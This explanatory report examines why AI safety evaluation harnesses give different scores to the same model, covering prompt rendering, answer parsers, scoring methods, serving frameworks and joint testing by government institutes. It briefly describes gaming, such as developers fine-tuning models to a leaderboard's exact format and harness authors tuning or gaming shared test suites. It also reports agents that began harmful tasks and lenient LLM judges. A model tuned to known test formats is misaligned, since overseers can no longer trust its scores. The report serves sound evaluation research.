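# Shared test suites and the consistency of independent AI safety evaluators

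## Harnesses, fixtures and conformance suites

AI developers, government institutes and private testing groups measure the safety of language models with benchmarks. A benchmark consists of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The items may be questions that invite a biased or false reply, or requests that a model should refuse. To run a benchmark, an evaluator needs an evaluation harness, the software that sends the items to a model, collects and scores the answers, and reports a result. Widely used harnesses include Inspect, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body; the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, maintained by the research group EleutherAI; and HELM, maintained by Stanford University. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one model through these harnesses at nominally the same settings and got scores about 22 percentage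 points apart on each of two benchmarks.

Browsers, compilers and database drivers are each written by several teams whose separate programs should behave alike. The teams in each field share a set of tests, called a conformance suite, to find out where their programs differ. Whether this would also work for AI evaluators depends on where their harnesses differ, which is easiest to see by following a single question.

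### One question on its way through a harness

BBQ is a hand-written benchmark for social bias. Many of its questions describe two people and then ask something the description doesn't answer, so a model that relies on a stereotype picks a wrong option. An invented example is "A 67-year-old and a 24-year-old sat down at a new booking system. Which of them could not work it?" The options are (A) the older one, (B) there is no way to tell, and (C) the younger one, and the correct answer is B.

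The harness first selects its items. Evaluators often run a sample of a large benchmark, so someone has to decide how many items to draw, from which part of the dataset and with which random seed. Using the same seed does not guarantee the same sample. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, each harness drew 300 items with seed 42 but used its own loader, and nothing ensured that the draws matched.

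Next the harness renders the prompt, turning the stored item into the text the model will receive. Li and colleagues took four templates from common practice. The simplest gives only the question and the word "Answer:". Another opens by telling the model that it is a careful and honest assistant, a third lists the options and asks for the single best one, and the last asks for step-by-step reasoning before a final letter. A harness may also put worked examples before the question or shuffle the options. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect shows a shuffle with a fixed seed, after which Inspect updates the stored correct letter to match. UK AISI changed Inspect to reject blank options because a blank could shift the answer letters, so a model could choose the right option and be marked wrong.

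Then comes the model call, and with it a large choice: the harness can let the model write a reply, or it can skip the writing and read off how probable the model finds each option. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the arithmetic of the second method as lm-eval performs it. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt *x* and an option *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, the harness computes

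log P(*a* | *x*) = Σᵢ log p(*a*ᵢ | *x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁)

and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. No term in the sum can be above zero, so long options start at a disadvantage. Suppose that "the older one" takes three tokens at −1.0 each, a total of −3.0, and "there is no way to tell" takes six at −0.7 each, a total of −4.2. The raw totals favour the stereotype. Divide each total by its number of tokens, as some evaluators do, and the unbiased answer wins.

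A harness that asks for a written reply has other settings, including randomness and maximum length. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) capped replies at 4,096 tokens in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* and found that 2.8% to 6.8% of them, depending on the model, were cut off before the reasoning finished.

To score a written reply, the harness also needs a parser to find the answer in the prose. The parser is usually a regular expression, a pattern that matches strings of a given form. A strict pattern misses answers in unexpected wording, and a loose one picks up letters that the model didn't give as its answer.

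Scoring compares the extracted letter with the stored one. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, if a reply yields no letter, Inspect's pattern-matching scorers mark it incorrect and count it as zero, though they log the reason. A model that wrote "I wouldn't guess that from someone's age" has arguably done what a bias benchmark should reward, but it would get the same zero as a model that chose the older person. An evaluator can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that does the scoring, but Inspect has the model under test grade its own reply unless the evaluator names another judge.

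Last, the harness combines the marks into a score. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the official script averages over all questions. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging the 57 subject scores instead changes the result by several percentage points. For example, if a model gets 90% of 900 questions about age right and 50% of 100 questions about disability, its score is 86% by the first method and 70% by the second.

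Errors in these steps often go unnoticed. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 problems that users had reported in 57 harnesses. In 8.3% of them, the code ran but returned wrong results, and more than half of those cases arose in computing scores. In one case, the lm-eval code for BBQ assumed fixed positions for the "unknown" answers, and on a dataset with a different layout it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without any error message. The 8.3% figure probably understates the problem because it includes only errors that users noticed and reported.

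### Specifications, suites, fixtures and test runners

In older fields the remedy starts with a specification, a document that states the required behaviour. A program built to it is an implementation: a browser engine, a compiler, or in principle an evaluation harness. Two careful teams can read the same sentence of a specification differently, and neither will discover this by rereading it. A conformance suite can reveal such differences through a shared set of tests that check whether independent implementations behave as the specification requires. An implementation's pass rate is the share of these tests it passes. The suite covers only a sample of the required behaviour. If a test conflicts with the specification, the specification is meant to prevail and the suite's maintainers should correct the test.

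Many suites consist largely of fixtures, which are fixed inputs stored with their expected outputs, usually in plain data files so that implementations in any programming language can use them. A program called the test runner reads the files, feeds each input to the implementation, and compares the result with the expected output to decide pass or fail. The runner also needs care, because one that ignores differences in capitalization and spacing when it compares two prompts will pass a harness that a stricter runner would fail.

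Most of the steps above are well suited to fixtures. A stored item should produce an exact prompt, a stored reply should produce a mark, and a list of marks should produce a score. The model call is the exception. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the way a server batches requests can change a model's output even when an evaluator repeats a run with the same model and settings. A fixture for a harness would therefore contain a reply saved from an earlier model call, and the suite itself would not call a model.

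### Testing a model and testing a harness

Benchmarks and conformance suites for harnesses are easy to confuse because both consist of stored questions with stored answers. Zhao and colleagues separate the benchmark, which defines what to measure, from the harness, which carries out the measurement, and observe that a sound metric in fragile software still gives unreliable results. A conformance suite would test only the harness software.

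| | Benchmark | Conformance suite for harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Under test | A model | The evaluator's software |
| Held fixed | The items and, ideally, the harness | Stored inputs, such as model replies, and their expected outputs |
| The implementer | The model developer | The harness author |
| What the implementer can game | The model's answers to known items or known formats | The harness's output on known fixtures |

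"Implementer" means something different in each column, so the lessons from other fields differ too. In a harness suite, the counterpart of a browser maker who tunes an engine to pass a known test is a harness author who tunes a parser. A model developer who tunes a model to a published benchmark is more like a chip maker who tunes a product to a published speed test. A perfect pass rate for a harness would show that it gave the expected output on the stored cases. It would not be evidence that any model is safe, or that the benchmark measures anything worth knowing.

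### One reply, two parsers

Suppose a model answers the question about the booking system with "The answer is (B), not A." A fixture would store that sentence, the correct letter B and the expected mark, "correct". Jo and colleagues print the patterns of several parsers, including two adapted from lm-eval. Three of those patterns treat the sentence as follows.

| Parser | Rule | What it extracts | Mark |
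|---|---|---|---|
| flexible-extract | The last letter from A to D in round brackets | (B) | Correct |
| last-extract | The last capital from A to D with no letter or digit on either side | A | Incorrect |
| strict-match | Everything after "The answer is", except the final character | (B), not A | Incorrect |

Each rule is reasonable on its own. Last-extract takes the final letter because models often correct themselves, so the last answer is usually the one they settle on. Here the reply explicitly rejects the stereotype, but last-extract records the stereotyped answer. The result also depends on punctuation, because the pattern needs a character after the letter. Without the closing full stop, last-extract would return B.

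Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 replies (5%) take this form. If the model chose correctly in all 50 and scores 80% with flexible-extract, it scores 75% with last-extract. A rival model that scores 77% and never phrases its answers this way would rank below the first model with flexible-extract and above it with last-extract. More generally, the gap is *p*(*c* − *r*), where *p* is the share of replies that take this form, *c* is the share of those in which the chosen letter is correct, and *r* is the share in which the rejected letter is correct. With *p* at 5%, *c* at 80% and *r* at 10%, the gap is 3.5 points.

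The 5% rate is invented but plausible. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on a corrected subset of MMLU. Their regular expressions found no answer in 5.5% of replies when the prompt left the format open, 8.2% when it asked for reasoning first, and 0.6% when it prescribed a format. The models were small (one to eight billion parameters), and missing answers are a different fault from conflicting ones, so these figures support only the order of magnitude.

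People identify the intended answer in a reply much more reliably than patterns do. When four annotators read the same 200 replies for Molfese and colleagues, their agreement on the intended answer averaged 0.985 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This is encouraging for anyone who has to write down expected marks. Some replies still require a decision, such as "Answer: C. bank" where "bank" is the text of option B. The annotators treated such replies as invalid, while Inspect's scorer for answers in a set format would presumably take the letter. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a separate language model extracts the answer and can return "NoAns" for a reply without a clear choice or "Multi" for one with conflicting choices, and the evaluators track the share of valid answers separately.

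### Gaming, overfitting and three open questions

If a harness fails the fixture above, its author might add a rule that drops any letter straight after the word "not". The harness would then pass, but it would still parse "I choose (B), although C is tempting" as C. This is overfitting to a suite, which means improving on its tests without a matching improvement in the behaviour they sample. Overfitting needs no bad intent, unlike gaming, which means deliberately raising a score in a way that the test's authors did not intend to reward. An author who stored the fixtures inside the harness and looked up the expected marks would be gaming the suite.

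Biderman and colleagues report that some practitioners fine-tuned models to the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran on lm-eval, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the software. The usual check for this is to hold some tests back. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* holds back a scaffold (the code that gives a model tools, memory and a loop so that it can act as an agent) and separates gains on it from gains on the scaffolds used in training.

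Anyone who proposes a shared suite for safety harnesses has three questions to answer, and the experience of other fields bears on each. One is whether a suite can make rival harnesses consistent, so that they give the same reply the same score even as every team keeps changing its code. Agreement alone is not enough, because if other harnesses had copied lm-eval's faulty treatment of BBQ, they would all have agreed on a wrong score. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, the same error in several implementations that were supposed to be independent.

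A suite can also silently replace the specification. Biderman and colleagues note that many popular benchmarks have no authoritative code for the way evaluators now run them. When lm-eval's developers choose its defaults, they give priority to any procedure that the people who train models widely agree on, and then to a clear official implementation. A suite's author would still have to write an expected mark beside "Answer: C. bank". Without a specification to consult, every harness would have to follow that mark to pass, whether or not anyone had debated it.

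The remaining question is how model developers and harness authors game the tests once a good result brings them customers, a contract or a certificate, and whether hidden tests or independent laboratories restrain them.

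## One benchmark, several harnesses

In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard used lm-eval, whereas Meta had adapted the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, tested eight models with lm-eval, the original code and HELM. According to its *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, LLaMA 65B scored 0.636 with the original code, 0.637 with HELM and 0.488 with lm-eval.

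### Three prompts and three scoring methods

The questions were identical, and each program put five worked examples before them. The prompts differed by a few words. The scoring differed more.

| | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
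| What the program scores | Probability of each letter, A to D | The letter the model generates | Probability of each full answer, letter and text |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The original code compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and takes the highest. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not an option. The original code still awards the point if the correct letter is more probable than the other three. HELM has the model generate its answer, so "Zygote" scores zero. The lm-eval code of the time compared the summed log probabilities of complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

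On all eight models, HELM and the original code gave scores within 0.024 of each other, even though they use different prompts and scoring methods. The lm-eval scores were lower for the strongest models and higher for the weakest, which narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 0.38 to 0.19. This suggests that lm-eval's full-answer scoring is the main cause of the difference, but Hugging Face did not change one element at a time, and lm-eval's prompt also lacked the subject line.

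Hugging Face found no clear best method. The original letter comparison gave the highest average score, which could be a reason to choose it if the aim is to bring out the most ability, but it rules out every answer except the four letters and may help weak models too much. While Hugging Face was writing up its findings, contributors to lm-eval rewrote that harness's MMLU task to resemble the original code and match its numbers, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. In effect the original code became the standard, although nobody had shown that its method was better.

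### How often the order of two models flips

LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B with the original code and with HELM, but loses to it with lm-eval. Li and colleagues define a rate for such reversals. Take two models, A and B, and a set *C* of configurations, meaning ways of running the same benchmark. Let *N*₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and *N*₋ the number in which B does. Then

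flip rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / |*C*|

where |*C*| is the number of configurations. The rate is the share of configurations that contradict the majority. It is zero if the order never reverses, and it can't exceed one half.

For LLaMA 65B against Falcon 40B, *N*₊ is 2, *N*₋ is 1 and |*C*| is 3, so the flip rate is 1/3, the highest possible value with three configurations. The rate understates how often two evaluators would disagree, because two of the three possible pairs of programs produce different winners. It also ignores margins, so a reversal by a tenth of a point counts as much as Falcon's 3.9-point lead on lm-eval.

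*SafetyRepro*, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the measure to BBQ and four other benchmarks. TruthfulQA's questions invite common falsehoods, CrowS-Pairs tests for social bias, ToxiGen tests whether a model recognizes implicit hate speech, and XSTest tests for needless refusals. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B, with weights compressed to four bits to fit on a consumer graphics card.

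For each model and benchmark, Li and colleagues varied the prompt template (four versions), the randomness of the output (three levels), the number of worked examples (zero, three or five) and the scoring method (parsing a written reply or comparing option probabilities). Randomness plays no part in comparing probabilities, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations with written replies and 4 × 3 = 12 with option probabilities. CrowS-Pairs allows only option probabilities, so it has 12 configurations, while the other four benchmarks have 48 each. That makes 204 configurations per model and 612 cells across the three models. Li and colleagues ran all of them in a single harness they wrote themselves, on a fixed sample of 292 or 295 items per benchmark.

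| Benchmark | Highest flip rate, all configurations | Written replies only | Option probabilities only | Orderings of the three models that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations ranked one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority. When Li and colleagues kept only the 12 configurations that use option probabilities, all of them ranked the three models in the same order. Agreeing on a scoring method would therefore have removed much of the instability on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but little of it on ToxiGen, where the order changed just as often within each method. The three models' average scores on ToxiGen are all between 76% and 81%, so small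 shifts can reorder them.

An evaluator who favours one model could choose settings that rank it higher. On XSTest, every possible ranking of the three models appears in the grid, and most of the settings come from common practice. Five of the six rankings remain after excluding the highest level of randomness, which no benchmark prescribes.

Larger models' scores varied less on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues reran four configurations on Qwen2.5 32B and Yi-1.5 34B. On XSTest, the gap between a model's best and worst scores fell with the larger model, from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49.4 points to 63.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi. Instability on TruthfulQA is therefore not limited to small models, though the study included no closed-weight models.

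### The same model in lm-eval, HELM and Inspect

The gaps of about 22 points between published harnesses come from a separate, much smaller test. Li and colleagues ran only Qwen2.5 7B, at 16-bit precision, without randomness or worked examples. On TruthfulQA it scored 46.0% in lm-eval, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points. The version of lm-eval they used had no BBQ task. The model scored lower in HELM than in Inspect on TruthfulQA but higher on BBQ, so no fixed correction could convert one harness's results into the other's.

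Li and colleagues warn against reading these gaps as errors, because the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-eval compares the probabilities of the full answers, much as it did on MMLU in 2023. Inspect compares the letters A to D and then looks up which letter is correct. HELM joins the question and options into one text and ranks the resulting candidates. The packages also wrapped the prompt in different chat templates, the markup that separates a user's message from a model's reply, and may also have drawn different items. Li and colleagues did not measure how much each difference contributes, which would require editing the task definitions in all three packages. They conclude that publishing the model, the settings and the random seed is not enough for others to reproduce an evaluator's score.

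A gap like this can arise because one harness has a bug, the harnesses legitimately measure different things, or the model runs on different software. Fixtures would help much more with some of these causes than with others.

### Differences in what a harness measures

Perplexity is the simplest example. It expresses how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, compare two programs that compute it from the same total loss *L*, the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gave to the text. One divides by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words:

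token perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*_tokens)

word perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*_words)

For Llama 2 7B on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the first formula gives 5.47 and the second gives 8.79. Both programs are correct, and lm-eval labels its figure as word perplexity. But a researcher who copies both numbers into one table under "perplexity", for instance to show how much a compression method degraded the model, is making an error.

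Answer format is a harder case. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. A parser scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones. Gringras began the wider study after reading that three government institutes got different results from one model on the maths benchmark GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
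|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that do not simply agree with the user) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Factual recall about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% |

An earlier report of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave a multiple-choice score of 83% on BBQ and a format gap of 16.2 points. The October 2026 version puts the score at 94.3% and the gap at 4.8 points. The score therefore changed by 11.3 points between versions, more than twice the remaining format gap. The other four rows stayed the same.

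A lenient judge could produce the same pattern as a real change in the models' answers. The earlier report rejected this explanation because MMLU scores moved in the opposite direction and factual recall hardly moved. That is weak evidence, since a judge can be lenient about bias and strict about exam answers, and the factual-recall result rests on only ten questions. A language model that audited 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers found no sign of leniency, but people have not yet marked them blind. In the October version, Gringras treats each gap as a property of the whole procedure, including question form and scoring, rather than a change in how safe the models are. Either way, evaluators have a practical problem, because the model with the best sycophancy score depends on the question form. GPT-5.2 scored best in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in open-ended form.

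A scaffold can also change the form of a question without anyone choosing to. One of the scaffolds Gringras tested, called map-reduce, has the model split a task into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and merge the results. Across four safety benchmarks, scores averaged 7.3 points lower with this scaffold than with direct calls. In a sample of 150 tasks, 75 came with answer options, but at most five of the sub-question calls in any position still contained them. Most of those calls therefore posed an open-ended question, even though the original task was multiple-choice.

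Fixtures can reveal that two harnesses measure different things. If a fixture stores the probabilities of a short text and the expected per-token perplexity, a harness that divides by the number of words will fail it. But whoever writes the fixture has to first decide that perplexity should be measured per token, or give the two quantities separate names and fixtures. In the MMLU case, a fixture could have exposed lm-eval's departure from the original code in a minute, but Hugging Face would still have had to decide which method to prefer.

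### Bugs

A bug is easier to define. It is behavior that the code's own authors did not intend. Li and colleagues found eight in their harness and reran the whole grid after fixing them. The most damaging one cut off the end of any prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. The question came last, so when several worked examples preceded it, the model sometimes never received it. Between the old and new versions, each model's average score changed by less than four points, but scores in individual cells changed by as much as 51.

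Another of the eight bugs reversed the direction of the stereotype in 84% of the CrowS-Pairs rows. The reported scores measured the size of a bias and not its direction, so they did not change, and anyone who compared only final scores would have missed the bug.

Gringras came close to publishing a false gap of 48 points. A faulty regular expression misread answers to the factual-recall questions, but the resulting scores looked ordinary. Gringras found the fault by comparing raw replies with their scores. The choice of scorer nearly distorted other findings too. Detecting refusals with keywords instead of an LLM judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

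Zhao and colleagues collected more cases of this kind in their survey of harness problems. In one, lm-eval gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores on every summarization task in a benchmark, and a user discovered the problem by comparing the scores with published results. In another, a widely used library's formula for the overlap between predicted and true image regions left out false positives. It therefore computed recall, the share of the true region that the prediction covers, so a model that marked the entire image would have scored perfectly.

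Fixtures suit these cases well. A stored reply with its expected mark would have exposed the faulty regular expression, and a small image with a hand-computed overlap would have exposed the wrong formula. Catching the reversed stereotypes would require a fixture that checks an intermediate value, and a fixture would have caught the truncated prompts only if somebody had thought to store a prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. Zhao and colleagues recommend two techniques that need no stored answer. A developer can run independent implementations of a metric on the same input and compare the results, or check rules that must always hold, such as that a perfect answer never lowers a score.

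Most of the problems users report are of another kind, however. Missing features account for 24.3% of them, poor documentation for 20.3%, missing checks on inputs or outputs for 17.2%, and changes in outside libraries and services for 7.6%. These figures count reports without weighting them by severity, so a minor wording complaint counts as much as a wrong safety score. Still, a shared suite would not reduce most of a harness maintainer's workload. Few harnesses have other protection against silent errors. Zhao and colleagues found that 22.8% can report the uncertainty of a score and 8.8% can warn users when results drop between runs.

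### Model serving

The serving framework, the software that loads the model's weights and generates text, sits between the harness and the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) compared five frameworks on six benchmarks, using three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline was a direct call to Hugging Face's Transformers library. The others were that library's pipeline wrapper, LangChain (which wraps the pipeline again), vLLM and Ollama.

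With randomness switched off, the pipeline wrapper reproduced the baseline exactly. The other frameworks did not, and the size of the difference depended on the model. Across 14 metrics scored from 0 to 1, the average difference for Llama 3.2 1B was 0.049 in LangChain and 0.055 in Ollama, but only 0.001 in vLLM. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the largest average difference was 0.025, in vLLM. For Gemma 3 1B, it was no more than 0.010 in any framework.

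Results on individual questions changed more than these averages show, because a change from right to wrong cancels a change from wrong to right. With some combinations of framework and settings, up to 40% of the verdicts on Llama's TruthfulQA answers differed from the baseline. Two evaluators could therefore report nearly equal scores but disagree about which questions the model got wrong.

Default settings widen the gaps. If the harness sets no maximum length, vLLM stops after 16 tokens and the Transformers library after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. A model that begins with a sentence of explanation may therefore be cut off before it answers in vLLM or Transformers. Masoudian and colleagues measured the variance in scores between frameworks at 0.00074 without randomness and 0.00190 with every framework on its defaults. The frameworks account for roughly 39% of the variation a user would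 see on default settings, and randomness and the settings account for the rest. This split is approximate because the causes interact, and the results come from very small models on one type of graphics card.

Zhao and colleagues report a more extreme case from lm-eval's users. Llama 2 7B scored 0.615 on TriviaQA when run with vLLM but 0.070 with Transformers, because lm-eval's code for the two frameworks handled tokens and the end of a reply differently.

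Fixtures can catch only some of these differences. LangChain used the same copy of the model in memory as the baseline, so its effect on Llama must come from how it assembles the prompt, and a fixture that stores the exact text the model should receive would catch that. A similar test could check that the harness always states a maximum length. Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference between vLLM and the baseline on Qwen to the order in which the two programs do their arithmetic. Computers round after each step, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token is chosen and therefore the rest of the reply. Fixtures use saved replies, so every harness could pass them and the evaluators would still get different scores from live models. Ollama has both problems, since it converts the weights to its own format and prepares prompts in its own way.

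### Tracing a gap after publication

An evaluator who finds two conflicting scores needs to know how each was produced. *Every Eval Ever* attempts to record this in one format. Batzner and colleagues designed a schema, a fixed structure for data files, in which each record describes one evaluation run. A record includes who ran the evaluation and whether they also developed the model, which model it was and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and what each metric means, including whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, replies and scores. Converters translate logs from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect into this format, and the public collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The collection keeps both MMLU scores of LLaMA 65B as valid records and notes the harness used for each.

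Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared their results with HELM's published ones item by item, which can reveal causes of disagreement that total scores hide. They could not compare results on a test of matching product listings, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows and the same HELM recipe had therefore selected different examples. On a reasoning test, the published replies of the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real replies with low scores. Batzner and colleagues attributed this to the way the model had been served. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the output.

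The schema doesn't change how a harness behaves. Its automatic check covers only whether a record has the required fields in the right form, so a wrong score in the right form passes. The schema also depends on information that evaluators seldom publish. Batzner and colleagues gathered results in 31 formats and found that, averaged across formats, 100% of records include the model's name, but only 23% include the temperature (the setting for randomness) and 23% the maximum reply length. The service or platform that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of all results, so when two scores in the collection conflict, a reader can almost never rule out model serving as the cause.

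## Government institutes test the same model

Gringras's study was prompted by a disagreement on GSM8K between the government institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore. In October and November 2024, the three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with public weights, for the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose public benchmarks on which strong models already scored near the top. Their staff met weekly, and each team recorded its settings. The network published the results that November in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

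### An error and a choice

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

GSM8K consists of school maths problems, each with one numerical answer. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how they parsed answers and limited reply length. After they aligned both, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one. The British score stayed 1.6 points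 below the American, about twice the combined standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The British team's worked examples apparently differed from the other two teams', which may have contributed.

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage. Its F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the reply's words that occur in the stored answer, with recall *R*, the share of the stored answer's words that occur in the reply:

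F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the stored answer is "March 1921" and the model replies "In March 1921", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. A model with the same knowledge would score 1 if told to copy only the shortest sufficient phrase. The American team spent extra time optimizing its prompt for this benchmark, so part of its lead may come from how its answers were worded. The pilot can't separate this effect from that of step-by-step reasoning, because the team changed both.

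The GSM8K gap was an error because each team's code measured something the team had not meant to measure. Anyone who reads a correct solution that the parser missed can see that it was marked wrongly, and Singapore's team had no reason to defend its 89.9. No team was testing how well a model reasons briefly, where a length limit could be deliberate.

On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, the different scores are useful for different purposes. A buyer who plans to use plain instructions would want the British or Singaporean figure, while an evaluator who wants to know how well the model can do would want the American one. Debugging will not make these scores agree, so the teams discussed reporting the spread of scores across prompting strategies. They also considered registering their methods before a test, which would show whether a difference had been intended.

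### From two platforms to one

The pilot ran the model on Inspect and on Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The Network wanted to start a discussion about making such toolkits work together. It did not publish scores by platform, so the pilot does not show how much the software contributed to any gap in results.

Later exercises relied more on central runs and common tools. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second, in which Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The prompts concerned privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The UK ran the cybersecurity tests on Inspect, with prompting strategies the members had agreed beforehand, and the Network found that this saved time in reviewing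 the results. A single harness gives consistent results, but leaves no second result that might reveal a bug. Australia and Japan provided a partial check by repeating the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether the computing environment mattered.

In the language tests, an LLM judge's marks looked fairly comparable across languages, but speakers of each language reviewed the replies and found discrepancies in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers had detailed annotation guides and had discussed the criteria at length, but still found room for interpretation within a single language.

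### Judging agents

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two agents on Moonshot, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of two LLM judges with those of human annotators, who saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final output. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

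The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, though not in Mandarin. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, which the humans counted as a failure and some judges counted as a pass. Other disputes were about the task itself, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The first version of the judges' instructions listed only ways to fail, so a successful run could still be flagged as a failure. The Network rewrote the instructions to define passes as well.

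In the cybersecurity part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU agreed on baseline settings in Inspect and then varied them one at a time. Removing a single tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate of one model, labelled E, but not that of Model F. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models.) Seah and colleagues suggest this is because Model F's settings restricted each choice to the 64 most probable tokens and cut off the least likely ones, whereas Model E's did not. Two evaluators can therefore report the same temperature and still allow very different amounts of randomness.

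The test environment was another source of error. UK AISI reports that the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores, and even perfectly accurate scoring would not have revealed this.

### Two pipelines for the same agents

The Singaporean and Korean institutes then deliberately built two separate pipelines for the same test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026), Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office tasks in which the agents could expose sensitive data even with no attacker involved. One task was to summarize a meeting for an outside company from notes that also mentioned plans to sue that company.

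Both institutes used the same scenarios, agents and scoring criteria, and ran every agent ten times per scenario. A fourth model was both the simulated user and the judge. Singapore used its own software, and its pipeline alternated between the agent and the user. Korea built on Inspect, and its pipeline required the agent to call the user as a tool. The institutes also used different tool servers, and Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps while Korea stopped one after 150 messages.

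| Scenarios and agent | Fully correct and safe runs, Singapore | Fully correct and safe runs, Korea | Correctness criteria met, Singapore | Correctness criteria met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six, Model A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Singapore's six, Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Singapore's six, Model C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Korea's six, Model A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
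| Korea's six, Model B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Korea's six, Model C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 89.7% | 74.2% |

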